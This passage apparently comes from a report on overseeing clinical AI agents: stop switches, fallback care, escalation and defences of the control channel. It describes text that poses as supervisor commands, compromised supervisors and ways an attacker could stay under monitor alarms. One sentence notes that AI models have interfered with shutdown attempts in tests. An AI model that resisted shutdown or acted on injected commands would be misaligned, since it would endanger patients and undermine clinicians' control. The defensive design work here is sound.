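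Even a cautious setting can do harm. Suppose the manufacturer tested its agent with furosemide increases of up to 40 mg, no more than once every three days, and a hospital lowers the maximum increase to 10 mg. A patient on 40 mg who needs 80 mg now reaches that dose on day nine instead of today, and may be in hospital by then. The manufacturer can argue that it never tested that setting, while the hospital can argue that it only made the agent more careful. If a supervisory agent changed the setting automatically, its developer is also involved in the dispute.

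The usual reply is to allow outside changes only within limits approved in advance, and UpDoc's insulin product shows that this can work. The FDA cleared the device with settings that clinicians choose for each patient, so changing those settings does not create a new device. The FDA also agreed in advance that UpDoc may update the maximum dose clinicians can select, provided that the company tests the change and the dosing logic stays deterministic.

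An external interface could follow the same pattern. The manufacturer would publish a list of settings that others may change remotely, with the values it has tested for each. For furosemide, the highest daily dose allowed without a signature might be set to 0, 40, 60 or 80 mg. The agent would reject a command to set it to 120 mg, whoever sent it. In *ClinGuard*, hospitals may similarly adjust the thresholds in the system's rules only within declared ranges, and the system rejects a configuration that leaves out a core protection.

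This answers the objection well for holds, refusals, approval requirements and simple limits, but less well for combinations of settings. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and a manufacturer will not test them all. It could test the extremes and the combinations that hospitals use most, and forbid the rest. The answer covers returning to an earlier version only if that version had its own authorisation and still works with the hospital's current systems.

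The reply also lets the manufacturer decide how much control to offer. A company that wanted to avoid interference could list two unimportant settings and claim to support external control. A standard would therefore need a minimum set of commands that every clinical agent accepts.

Responsibility would be clearer but not settled. The manufacturer would answer for how the agent behaves anywhere in the tested range, the health system for the setting it chooses within that range, and the supervisory agent's developer for the commands its software sends. A signed log would show who set what and when. The parties would still need to agree in their contracts on how to share the blame if a permitted setting was a poor choice for one patient.

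### Attacks on the control channel

An interface that can change treatment for thousands of patients is an attractive target for attackers. ARPA-H requires end-to-end encryption and role-based access controls. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the commands, but it does not stop someone with a stolen key or an account with too many permissions.

| Threat | What could happen in the furosemide case | Main defence |
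|---|---|---|
| Forged or replayed command | An attacker releases an order that the supervisor held | Signatures, unique numbers and expiry times |
| Text that poses as a command | A message or document tells the agent that the supervisor has approved 160 mg | Accept commands only through a separate channel |
| Compromised supervisor | It approves every order, or refuses every one | Limits it cannot loosen, and alarms on unusual decisions |
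| Excessive privileges | An attacker uses the supervisor's account to write new prescriptions | Separate credentials for each task and site |
| Blocked connection | A hold never arrives | A gate that sends nothing without approval |

Language models are especially vulnerable to text that looks like a command, because they receive instructions and data in the same form. A rule in the prompt to ignore such text is a weak defence. It is safer for the component that sends orders to check for a signed approval and never read the conversation. *ClinGuard* cites an experiment in which separate AI monitors intercepted all 162 staged attacks on messages between agents. The experiment included no harmless messages, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored the same.

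A compromised supervisor is harder to detect than a forged command because its signatures are genuine, so its power should be limited from the start. If it can hold orders but not write them, and tighten limits but not loosen them, an attacker cannot use it to prescribe 160 mg. The agent's built-in limits should also apply to orders the supervisor has approved.

The attacker could still make the supervisor approve all of the agent's own mistakes. *ClinGuard* would raise an alarm when approvals reach 100 per cent without a recent change of policy, or when the pattern of agreement moves away from that unit's normal range. A careful attacker could stay within that range by having the supervisor refuse a few harmless orders. Planting known errors from time to time and checking that the supervisor catches them would expose the attack more reliably.

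Mass refusal is easier to notice. A supervisor that usually stops 77 of 1,000 outputs and suddenly stops 600 is broken, under attack or reacting to a serious fault in the agent. Software cannot safely decide which of these is true, so the protocol should bring in the hospital's safety team when refusals exceed a set number per hour.

People often grant excessive privileges for convenience. An engineer might, for example, connect the supervisor through an existing administrator account to save a week of work. Narrow credentials limit the damage from any later mistake. On Amigo's platform, the server fixes which organisation's data and which record an agent may write to, so the restriction holds even if the model supplies another patient's identifier. A supervisor's credentials could work in the same way. One could permit holding orders at a single site, and another, assigned to someone else,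 could permit changing that site's limits.

A gate that blocks everything it cannot verify protects patients from forged approvals, but an attacker who disables it can still stop the agent from changing any doses. *ClinGuard* authorises nothing if it cannot confirm the policy version or write to its log, and its developers acknowledge that hospitals must plan for its failure. If the gate fails, the hospital needs another way to treat patients whose orders are waiting.

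## Stopping an agent without abandoning the patient

A clinical agent leaves unfinished work when it stops. A prescription for a new dose may be on its way to the pharmacy, a blood test result may still need review, and the patient will record another weight the next morning. A protocol therefore has to specify how to end the agent's ability to act and who takes over its patients' care.

### What "kill switch" leaves out

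Hospitals often call the stop function a kill switch. People use the phrase for several things that a protocol has to keep apart:

| Term | Meaning | In the furosemide case |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent starts nothing new for a limited time, then carries on from where it was | The dose increase waits for 15 minutes |
| Safe mode | The agent may do only a short list of low-risk things | It collects weights and connects a breathless patient to a nurse, but proposes no doses |
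| Stop | The agent cannot act, within a stated scope, until somebody restarts it | It sends no orders or messages and reads no weights |
| Fallback care | A person or a simpler service takes over the patient | A heart failure nurse reads the weights and calls the patient |

Fallback care depends on staff being available, so a hospital can have a working kill switch and still leave its patients with nobody.

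ARPA-H is not much clearer. If the clinical agent's reasoning gets worse, ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to start a "hard-stop analysis" and, if necessary, switch the clinical agent to safe mode. This could mean that the agent stops while somebody investigates, or that it keeps working in safe mode. A patient who calls with chest pain during the analysis would get an answer only if the agent keeps working.

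### Where a stop takes effect

A stop can take effect in the agent itself or in one of three systems around it. Each leaves something running:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Manufacturer | Everything, if the agent obeys | A faulty agent ignores or misreads the command |
| The software that runs the agent | Manufacturer or its cloud supplier | All of the agent's computing | Messages already in another system's queue go out, or automatic recovery restarts the program |
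| The agent's credentials | Health system | Access to records and ordering | The agent keeps talking to patients, and access passes already issued may work until they expire |
| The record system | Health system | New orders from the agent | The agent keeps reading records and giving advice |

The tidiest option is to stop inside the agent, as UpDoc's insulin product does when it locks after an unexpected symptom. The agent can then finish its sentence, tell the patient what happens next and list what it has left to do. But a stop should not depend on the agent to carry it out, because the fault that prompted the stop may also affect how the agent handles the command. An attacker who controls the agent could also make it confirm a stop that never happened. In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

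Some medical devices already have a stop that bypasses the controlling software. *Auricular vagus nerve stimulator for closed-loop biofeedback-based operation* describes a device that stimulates a nerve at the ear. If the voltage or current goes outside its limits, the device cuts power to the stimulation without involving the microcontroller that runs it. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* reviews machines that adjust drugs for low blood pressure, and likewise places alarms, fallback behaviour and the clinician's override in a layer separate from the logic that picks the dose.

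The stimulator has one output, so cutting the power is enough to stop it. A clinical agent reaches patients through orders, telephone calls and text messages, and stopping it requires closing all three routes. A health system can block orders itself. It can close the telephone route only if it controls the number patients call, and then it can forward those calls to a nurse at the same moment. If the manufacturer controls the number, patients who call will get either no answer or a faulty agent until the manufacturer acts.

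A dependable stop would act at several of these places in sequence. The record system immediately blocks new orders from the agent. The agent then has perhaps 30 seconds to end its conversations and hand over its unfinished work. After that, the health system withdraws the agent's credentials and the manufacturer shuts down the program, whether or not the agent has replied.

### A treatment interrupted halfway

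In the furosemide case, the block on new orders might take effect at 07:09:41, one second after the record system accepted the order for 80 mg. At that point, the agent has not yet requested the potassium test or told the patient about the new dose.

The patient may now be in more danger than before the agent began. The pharmacy will prepare the 80 mg prescription, and the patient may take it on top of the 40 mg tablets at home, for a total of 120 mg a day. The higher dose will make the patient lose potassium, and no test will detect the loss. The scale will keep sending weights to software that no longer reads them.

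Cancelling the order automatically would be wrong if the 2 kg is fluid, because the patient needs the higher dose. Letting the agent finish would be right if the hospital stopped it for a network fault, but wrong if the agent had been doubling doses without good reason. A clinician therefore has to decide. The potassium test need not wait, since the result is useful at either dose. After a stop, another system should be able to place orders that only gather information.

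Manufacturers can also reduce the danger by changing the order of the steps. If the agent books the potassium test before it raises the dose, a stop between the two leaves the patient with an unnecessary blood test, which is much better than a higher dose without a test. The new order does not remove the problem, because someone still has to read the result several days later.

To prevent these failures, a stop message has to list the unfinished actions, because otherwise nobody knows that the test is missing. It also has to name a responsible person, because a list without one may sit in a shared inbox. The patient needs a notice too, because the patient decides which medicines to take.

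| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope and reason | All activity by version 3.2 at this site; unexplained dose increases in three other patients |
| Last event | 1846, at 07:09:40 |
| Unfinished actions | Potassium test not requested; patient not told of the new dose; daily weights need a reader |
| Changes still taking effect | Furosemide 40 to 80 mg, ordered but not yet taken |
| Responsible person | The heart failure nurse on duty, by name, with a time by which to decide |
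| Notice to the patient | "Our heart assistant is off today. Take one 40 mg tablet, as before, and keep taking your other medicines. A nurse will call you before noon. If you are short of breath at rest, call an ambulance." |

The health system should build the list from its own copy of the event stream, because a broken agent may be unable to supply one. The notice should go out through a separate messaging service, in wording that clinicians approved beforehand.

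The row on changes still taking effect comes from guidance on closed-loop devices, which measure something in a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that a device leaving automatic mode tell the user how much drug it has delivered, how the patient's vital signs have changed, why it switched and how to resolve the problem. It also suggests that any limit on the total dose include drug the body has not yet responded to. A clinical agent might treat a dose change as finished once the patient confirms it, even though the patient's potassium may keep falling for days.

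The list can be long. In the earlier example, an agent with 2,000 patients raised 380 diuretic doses in a month. If each increase needs a potassium test within seven days, about 90 patients will be in that window whenever the agent stops.

The FDA also warns that automatic adjustments can hide a patient's decline. If the agent has had to raise the dose three times in two months to keep a patient's weight at 82 kg, the heart failure is probably getting worse, but a nurse who takes over and sees only the steady weight may conclude that all is well. The handover should therefore include the dose history as well as the latest readings.

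### How much to stop

Every stop command should specify a scope wide enough to protect patients without interrupting care unnecessarily.

| Scope | When it fits | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A single wrong order | The agent repeats the mistake with the next patient |
| One patient | Another person's data in the record, or the patient asks | Other patients may have the same mix-up |
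| One site | Bad local data, such as weights in pounds | Other sites stay exposed if the cause is not local |
| One version | A fault that began with an update | Sites without a working earlier version lose the agent |
| The whole fleet | Stolen keys, or a serious fault of unknown cause | Every fallback team gets its patients on the same morning |

The cause of a problem is often unclear in the first few minutes. If four patients' doses double overnight, the hospital could stop the agent from changing doses across the site, check which version doubled them, and then narrow the stop to that version. If the hospital began by stopping changes only for those four patients, the agent could still double another patient's dose.

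Unlike a stop at one hospital, a fleet-wide stop can overwhelm fallback care that several hospitals share. For example, a manufacturer's nurse line staffed to cover one hospital could not cover ten at once.

### When the link to the supervisor fails

A stop command cannot reach an agent whose connection is down. Missed heartbeat signals alert the supervisory agent to the lost contact within seconds, but don't show its cause. The clinical agent may have crashed, or it may have lost only its link to the supervisory agent and still be talking to patients as usual.

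Permissions that expire unless renewed solve part of this problem. The supervisory agent might give the clinical agent permission to work for one minute at a time, and renew it every 20 seconds. If the link fails, the permission expires without a stop command having to get through. The systems that receive the agent's orders and calls should check the expiry time, since a faulty agent might keep working after its permission expires.

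The length of the permission is a compromise between limiting unsupervised contacts and keeping calls connected. At 200 patient contacts an hour, an agent could start about three contacts without supervision before a one-minute permission lapsed, or 200 before a one-hour permission did. But a five-second permission would cut off callers whenever the network was briefly delayed. Orders that pass through a gate don't need this timer because they can't go out without approval.

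The protocol must then specify whether the agent halts or continues in safe mode. A similar question has a tested answer in automated insulin delivery, where a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Halting is unsafe because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin.

In two trial protocols, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin delivery* and *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump returns to a preprogrammed insulin rate within 30 minutes if it loses the glucose readings. This limits the risk of both too much and too little insulin. If the algorithm fails but the readings continue, the pump can still suspend insulin when glucose falls too low. The six-month trial provides a 24-hour telephone helpline.

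According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, all existing closed-loop insulin systems fall back on a preprogrammed rate, and a poorly set rate can keep the patient's glucose too high or too low.

For furosemide, the equivalent is the last dose that passed every check. The fallback plan can become outdated, however. Over six months, an agent might raise a patient's dose from 40 to 80 mg while the clinic's written plan still lists 40 mg. If the agent stops and a nurse follows that plan, the fluid will return. The health system should therefore update the fallback dose after every accepted change, and have a clinician review it if the agent's recent changes prompted the stop.

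The formal rules for closed-loop devices fit a clinical agent only partly. The international standard is IEC 60601-1-10, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The first edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), covers controllers that use neural networks and systems whose parts are far apart, but it applies to electrical equipment that acts on a measurement from the patient's body. The furosemide agent has no pump and relies on the patient, who may forget, to take a tablet, so it probably falls outside the standard. The FDA's guidance recommends following the standard on fallback modes, but it is not binding and gives no specific advice on machine learning.

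The FDA recommends that a device in fallback mode should not hinder the user in taking over, and this applies easily to agents. For example, an agent in safe mode should not leave a half-finished order in the record that blocks the nurse from entering a new one.

Safe mode is better when the agent is working properly and only the link has failed. The agent could keep collecting weights, reminding patients to take their current doses, passing abnormal results to a clinician and connecting urgent callers to a nurse. A full halt is better when the language model may be at fault or under an attacker's control, because in safe mode the same model would still decide which callers are urgent. Manufacturers could avoid this problem by running safe mode on simpler software, such as a recorded message and a fixed list of questions.

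### What a stop costs

Suppose an agent handles 200 patient contacts an hour and 2 per cent of them are urgent. A six-hour stop affects 1,200 contacts, including 24 urgent ones that fallback care has to handle. The volume is realistic, since the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that an AI assistant at WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania, handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, or about 190 an hour. The urgent share is an assumption, and it would be lower for an assistant that mostly books appointments.

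One or two nurses could probably handle 24 urgent calls in six hours if they knew which calls were urgent. If a nurse needs two minutes to find out, screening 200 calls an hour takes 400 minutes of work, which requires nearly seven nurses. If a fixed list of questions passes on only the most worrying tenth, and each of those calls takes a nurse six minutes, two nurses are enough, provided the questions catch nearly all the urgent calls.

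A stop is worth its cost if it prevents more harm than it causes. Four quantities matter: the probability *p* that the agent really has a fault, the chance *f* that a contact with the faulty agent causes serious harm, the urgent share *u*, and the extra chance *d* that an urgent contact ends in serious harm because fallback care handles it. Over *N* contacts, running the agent causes *N* × *p* × *f* expected cases of harm, and stopping it causes *N* × *u* × *d*. *N* cancels out, so the rule is to stop if

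*p* × *f* > *u* × *d*.

The table applies the rule to the six-hour example. It assumes a 30 per cent probability of a fault that would seriously harm one contact in 100.

| Choice | Harm from the fault | Harm from the interruption | Total expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent running | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Stop, with good fallback care (*d* = 10%) | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Stop, with poor fallback care (*d* = 20%) | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
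| Safe mode that avoids the faulty function (*d* = 2%) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same evidence justifies a full stop at a hospital with good fallback care but not at one with poor fallback care. A hospital that saves money on its nurse line would therefore have to tolerate a more dangerous agent before switching it off.

Narrow stops are also easier to justify under the rule. At the site with 2,000 patients, the agent raises about 13 diuretic doses a day, so stopping dose increases for six hours delays about three of them. This disrupts care so little that a weak suspicion is enough to justify it. Pausing the whole agent for 15 minutes also causes fairly little disruption. It affects 50 contacts, one of them urgent, and may give staff time to find out whether the fault is real.

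No one will know these four numbers accurately at seven in the morning, so a hospital would do better to estimate them before launch and turn them into thresholds, such as "stop all dose changes after two unexplained doublings in a day". The rule also counts all serious harm equally and leaves out the work of handing over each patient. With about 90 open potassium tests to trace each time, three short stops in a week may create more work than one long one.

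Stopping an agent tends to become harder as a hospital relies more on it. The FDA's guidance warns of skill degradation, in which people lose the ability to make decisions that automation usually makes for them. Nurses who have not adjusted a diuretic for two years will be slower and less sure when the agent stops. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, Umberto Tachinardi of UC Health in Cincinnati contrasted hospital systems with personal chatbots, which people can stop using if they dislike them.

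### What hospitals were planning in 2026

By autumn 2026, some health systems were designing a way to stop an AI tool before they launched it, according to Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other technology leaders (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). This makes sense because several features a stop needs are hard to add later, such as separate credentials for the agent, control of its telephone number and a contract that obliges the manufacturer to shut the agent down on request.

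Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in Las Vegas on 18 November that health systems should answer the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) takes that authority to include an immediate override, a suspension across a unit and the decision to restart. Different people may make these decisions, but someone has to be able to order an immediate override at any hour.

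A procedure for stopping an agent is useless if nobody on shift is allowed to use it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse who spends a week looking for a colleague able to override the hospital's AI scheduling system and finds none. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so the story cannot establish how common the problem is.

Existing kill switches may also be a poor guide to what a prescribing agent needs. In the Becker's article *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), Richard Zane of UCHealth in Colorado lists an immediate kill switch and a ban on access to ordering among the safeguards for its agents. Those agents handle documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling, so stopping one may leave an appointment unbooked but cannot leave a patient on a doubled dose without a blood test. In the same article, Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag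 Health System in California doubts that the oversight needed to fully deploy agents is broadly in place yet.

These sources are evidence of intentions, and none of them measures how quickly a hospital can stop an agent or what happens to the patients afterwards.

### Drills and restart

A drill can supply those measurements. The FDA recommends that manufacturers of closed-loop devices verify that users can respond to a fallback mode and perform the expected tasks, taking account of their reaction time and training. A hospital could do the same with synthetic patients in its live system, including one whose dose the agent has just doubled. Staff would send the stop without warning the fallback team and record:

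- how long the record system takes to refuse a harmless test order from the agent;
- how many unfinished actions reach a named person, and how soon;
- whether the patient notice goes out, and whether someone answers the number it gives.

The hospital should test each enforcement point with the others switched off, because a working block at the record system can hide a credential that nobody has withdrawn. It should run some drills at night or at weekends, when fewer people are available to take over.

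Restarting an agent can be as risky as stopping it. While the agent is off, a nurse might tell the patient by telephone to take 80 mg for three days and then return to 40 mg. If the prescription record still lists 40 mg, the restarted agent will attribute the patient's weight loss to 40 mg and may recommend too low a dose next time. For closed-loop devices, the FDA recommends that the device ask the user what treatment they gave before it resumes automatic control. A clinical agent should do the same for each patient.

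The agent should also discard every proposal it had not completed before the stop and reassess the patient from current data. Otherwise it might send yesterday's order for 80 mg to a patient whose clinician has since decided against it. It should discard delayed messages too, or patients who have already spoken to a nurse will receive older, possibly conflicting advice.

Before a named person authorises the restart, the health system should either know what caused the fault or keep the affected function off. Staff should also have reviewed the patients whose treatment the fault may have changed. The manufacturer can then test the corrected agent on the stored cases that led to the stop, which takes minutes and shows whether the error returns.

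That test will not reveal new errors introduced by the correction. To catch those, the agent could resume with a clinician signing every dose increase. If clinicians found no serious error in 99 proposals in a row, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that the serious error rate was below 3 per cent, ARPA-H's second-year limit. At 13 increases a day, a six-hour stop could therefore lead to nearly eight days of clinician review.

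## Escalation: bringing in a human who can act

A hold or a stop gives people time, but somebody still has to decide what the patient should take. A clinical system can involve that person in three ways. An alert notifies someone of a problem. An escalation makes a particular person responsible for resolving it by a deadline. In a handover, that person takes control and the agent stops acting on the matter.

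Suppose the supervisory agent has held the order for 80 mg of furosemide. An alert might be a red line on a dashboard that six people can see, and each may assume a colleague is dealing with it. An escalation goes to the nurse practitioner on call, who has half an hour to decide. The handover begins when the nurse practitioner calls the patient, and from then on the agent sends no messages about the dose.

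Escalation is useless if the person it reaches cannot act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for human oversight in which an overseer must be able to see when action is necessary and have the control to take it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. A nurse who receives a dosing question at home is in that position if they are not allowed to prescribe or cannot open the record. The software should therefore check what a role is allowed to do before sending that role a case.

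### The escalation message

Suppose the furosemide increase was cancelled in the morning because of the raised creatinine result. A clinician kept the patient on 40 mg and booked another kidney test for the next day. At 02:08 that night, the patient writes to the agent that they woke up short of breath and had to sit up. The agent asks questions and learns that the patient's breathing has eased and they have no chest pain.

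If the patient were breathless even at rest, the agent should tell them to call an ambulance and inform a clinician afterwards. As it is, a clinician has to weigh the fluid against the risk to the kidneys.

| Field | Content of escalation E3 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | New breathlessness at night after a cancelled diuretic increase |
| Urgency | Needs a decision tonight |
| Summary | Heart failure. Up 2 kg in three days, ankles swollen. Woke breathless at 02:05, better sitting up, no chest pain |
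| Evidence | Weights; yesterday's raised creatinine; potassium 19 days old; link to the conversation |
| Action held | Furosemide 40 to 80 mg, cancelled yesterday at 07:31 |
| Decision needed | Treat at home tonight, or send to hospital? |
| Deadline | 02:45 |
| Responsible role | Nurse practitioner on call, by name |
| Acknowledgement | Accept or decline by 02:17 |
| Next responder | Cardiologist on call, then the hospital's duty physician |
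| If nobody decides | Tell the patient to go to the emergency department |

The deadline is a clock time because labels such as "urgent" vary between products. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes Sentinel, an AI agent that sorts readings from home monitors. In Sentinel, "urgent" means someone contacts the patient within 24 hours and "emergency" means within 60 minutes, so neither label fits a patient who needs an answer in half an hour.

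The summary has to be short enough for someone who has just woken up to read on a phone. The trigger is mainly for the safety team, who can later count which triggers led to useful calls and which woke people unnecessarily.

### An unanswered call at night

| Time | Sender | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:12 | Clinical agent | Sends E3. Tells the patient to stay sitting up, expect a call by 02:45, and call an ambulance if the breathlessness returns |
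| 02:12 | Paging system | Delivers E3 to the nurse practitioner's telephone |
| 02:17 | Paging system | No acknowledgement; sends E3 to the cardiologist as well |
| 02:20 | Cardiologist | Accepts E3 |
| 02:22 | Nurse practitioner | Tries to accept E3 and learns that the cardiologist has it |
| 02:25 | Cardiologist | Calls the patient; the agent stops advising on breathing and the dose |
| 02:34 | Cardiologist | Sends the patient to the emergency department |
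| 03:40 | Emergency department | Reports that the patient has arrived; the cardiologist closes E3 |

The protocol should count an alert as acknowledged only when a person accepts the case. Delivery at 02:12 proves only that the telephone was on, and a read receipt or an automatic reply should not stop the clock either. A clinician who is busy with another patient should be able to decline, so that the case moves on at once without waiting for the rest of the five minutes to pass.

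Only one person should own the case at a time. If the system had let the nurse practitioner accept it too, the patient might have received two calls with different doses. Until somebody accepts the case, the hospital's paging system has to keep escalating it. The timer should run in the paging system because the escalation would otherwise stop if the clinical agent crashed at 02:13.

The waiting times have to fit within the deadline. If *n* people each get *w* minutes to answer, and the one who accepts needs *d* minutes to read the case and reach a decision, the rule is

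*n* × *w* + *d* ≤ *T*,

where *T* is the time available. E3 has 33 minutes. Allowing 15 minutes for the decision and five for each answer leaves room to try three people. With ten minutes for each answer, there is time for only one. If each person answers in time on 80 per cent of nights, trying one person leaves 20 per cent of such cases unanswered and trying three leaves 0.8 per cent. This assumes that the three fail to answer for unrelated reasons. If all three depend on the same paging network, one fault silences them all, so at least one should be reachable by another route.

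The last field of the message sets the default action if nobody answers. In E3 the default is to send the patient to hospital, because waiting at home with worsening fluid buildup is more dangerous. For a question about a routine dose increase, silence can count as a refusal, as it does when a hold expires.

### Why too much escalation is a failure

Too little escalation can leave a breathless patient with no human help, while too much uses up the attention of the people who would have helped. The supervisor in the earlier example, with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, produced 77 alerts per 1,000 outputs. At that rate, a service with 2,000 outputs a day would have 154 alerts a day, which would take nearly 13 clinician-hours at five minutes each.

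A hospital can change that total by moving the threshold at which the supervisor flags an output. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The table shows four thresholds, with invented but plausible accuracy figures. In each case, 60 of the 2,000 outputs contain a serious error. The last column assumes the hospital has only eight clinician-hours a day, enough for 96 alerts, and that clinicians take alerts in the order they arrive.

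| Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | Clinician-hours needed | Errors the supervisor never flags | Errors missed with only 8 clinician-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 350 | 29 | 1 | 44 |
| 95% | 95% | 154 | 13 | 3 | 24 |
| 85% | 98% | 90 | 7.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 99.5% | 52 | 4.3 | 18 | 18 |

The most sensitive setting is the safest with unlimited staff, but it is by far the worst with only eight hours of staff time, because nearly three-quarters of the alerts go unread and most of the errors are among them. Choosing the supervisor's threshold therefore requires knowing how many people will answer the alerts. Ranking the alerts by urgency would help, provided the supervisor can identify the serious ones.

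The sum also assumes that clinicians pay full attention to every alert. Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones, makes this unlikely. Kim and colleagues cite research on remote monitoring and decision support in which staff overrode 37.9 to 59.6 per cent of alerts. An override can be correct, so these figures do not measure how many real problems staff dismissed.

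To avoid unnecessary escalations, Sentinel's instructions forbid it to escalate solely because a patient has had no recent contact with a clinician, has a chronic disease that has long been poorly controlled, or has many illnesses. Most heart failure patients would meet at least one of those criteria every day. Sentinel also labels the kind of follow-up each reading needs, so a report of a broken scale can go to someone who fixes equipment.

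However, a week has 168 hours, so keeping one clinician available around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A small hospital would have to pay for most of that cover even if the agent called someone only twice a week. Sharing an on-call service between hospitals reduces the cost, but its clinicians then need access to every hospital's records and permission to prescribe there.

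### Telemonitoring with and without a response

Four randomised trials of telemonitoring, in which heart failure patients send readings from home, offer evidence on whether data help when nobody is well placed to respond. Tele-HF and BEAT-HF took place in the United States, and TIM-HF and TIM-HF2 were led from Germany.

| Trial | Patients | Who handled the data | Result, monitored against usual care |
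|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-HF (2010) | 1,653, recently in hospital with heart failure | The patients' clinicians reviewed symptoms and weights that patients reported daily by telephone | Readmission or death within 180 days: 52.3% against 51.5% |
| TIM-HF (2011) | 710 outpatients with chronic heart failure | Physician-led centres, around the clock | Deaths per 100 patient-years: 8.4 against 8.7 |
| BEAT-HF (2016) | 1,437, leaving six Californian hospitals | Central nurses reviewed readings, followed protocols and telephoned patients | Readmission within 180 days: 50.8% against 49.2% |
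| TIM-HF2 (2018) | 1,571, in hospital with heart failure within the past year, without major depression | A physician-led centre, around the clock | Deaths per 100 patient-years: 7.9 against 11.3 |

Only TIM-HF2 showed a clear benefit, with about one fewer death for every 29 patients monitored for a year. The true reduction in the death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute the success to a staffed centre whose clinicians had response protocols and could change patients' medicines. They report that the benefit disappeared within a year after monitoring stopped.

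Their account of Tele-HF supports this. Over six months, the average patient produced 35 readings or answers that required staff to make contact, and there was no set procedure for responding to these signals. For 2,000 patients, that would mean nearly 400 contacts a day, or about 32 clinician-hours at five minutes each. Some patients never used the system, and many of the others used it less over time.

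Of the other two trials, BEAT-HF had nurses who followed protocols, but its readmissions did not fall. TIM-HF had physicians on duty day and night, but its death rate hardly differed from that of usual care. TIM-HF2 then enrolled the kind of patient who had seemed to benefit in TIM-HF: people with a recent hospital stay and no major depression. Patient selection may therefore explain as much of TIM-HF2's success as the response did. The BEAT-HF paper suggests that its own trial may have failed because daily weights and symptoms don't give enough warning that a patient is about to deteriorate.

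The trials fit the view that a prompt response by someone with authority is necessary, but they do not prove it, because no trial gave two groups the same data and varied only the response. They are much better evidence that a prompt response is not sufficient. An agent that escalates every 2 kg weight gain to a cardiologist within five minutes might still fail to keep patients out of hospital if weight gain poorly predicts who is getting worse.

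### What the Sentinel study adds

AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors patients with chronic diseases, built Sentinel to supply the context that a weight reading alone lacks. The agent uses the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 tools, most of which retrieve parts of the patient's record, such as medicines, past readings and notes from other hospitals. It chooses which tools to use for each reading. It made about 14 tool calls per reading it judged an emergency and about nine per reading it judged harmless.

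Kim and colleagues tested it on 500 stored readings from 340 patients, nearly a third of whom had heart failure. Three of six clinicians classified each reading, and their majority vote counted as the correct answer. Removing ties left 467 readings.

| Measure | Sentinel's result |
|---|---|
| Emergencies it classified as emergencies | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Emergency or urgent readings it flagged as either | 92 of 104 (88.5%) |
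| Other readings it left unflagged | 311 of 363 (85.7%) |
| Exact agreement on all four levels | 69.4% |
| Same answer in five repeated runs (separate set of 100 readings) | 83% |
| Median time and cost per reading | 94.5 seconds, $0.34 |

The team also compared the agent with individual clinicians, leaving one out at a time. The agent found 97.5 per cent of emergencies and the clinicians together found 60 per cent. However, the agent could search the whole record, while the clinicians read summaries prepared in advance and might have done better if they could have opened, for example, last month's hospital letter. The difference would be a strong argument for letting the agent decide whom to wake if it held in practice.

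The results have other limits. The test included only 24 emergencies, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 79 per cent. All the authors worked for AnsibleHealth. Reviewers re-examined cases in which the agent had been more cautious than the clinicians, and sided with the agent in nearly all of the 17 largest disagreements. Such a review can only raise the agent's score unless cases in which the agent was less cautious are also reviewed. Most importantly, the test ran on stored data and did not affect anyone's care, so it measured the agent's triage but not what happened after an escalation.

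Even good triage leaves clinicians with a lot of work. Sentinel flagged 144 of the 467 readings, or 308 per 1,000. At 2,000 readings a day from similar patients, that would be about 617 flags and 51 clinician-hours. Even if better software removed the false alarms, about 37 of those hours would remain, because the clinicians themselves considered 22 per cent of the readings urgent or worse.

### Automation bias: when the reviewer agrees too easily

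A clinician who answers an escalation may still accept a wrong suggestion from the software, a tendency called automation bias. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can miss wrong outputs and introduce errors of their own.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

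Training does not seem to remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice available. For half the doctors, the advice in three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, while the others scored 85 per cent. The trial was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients.

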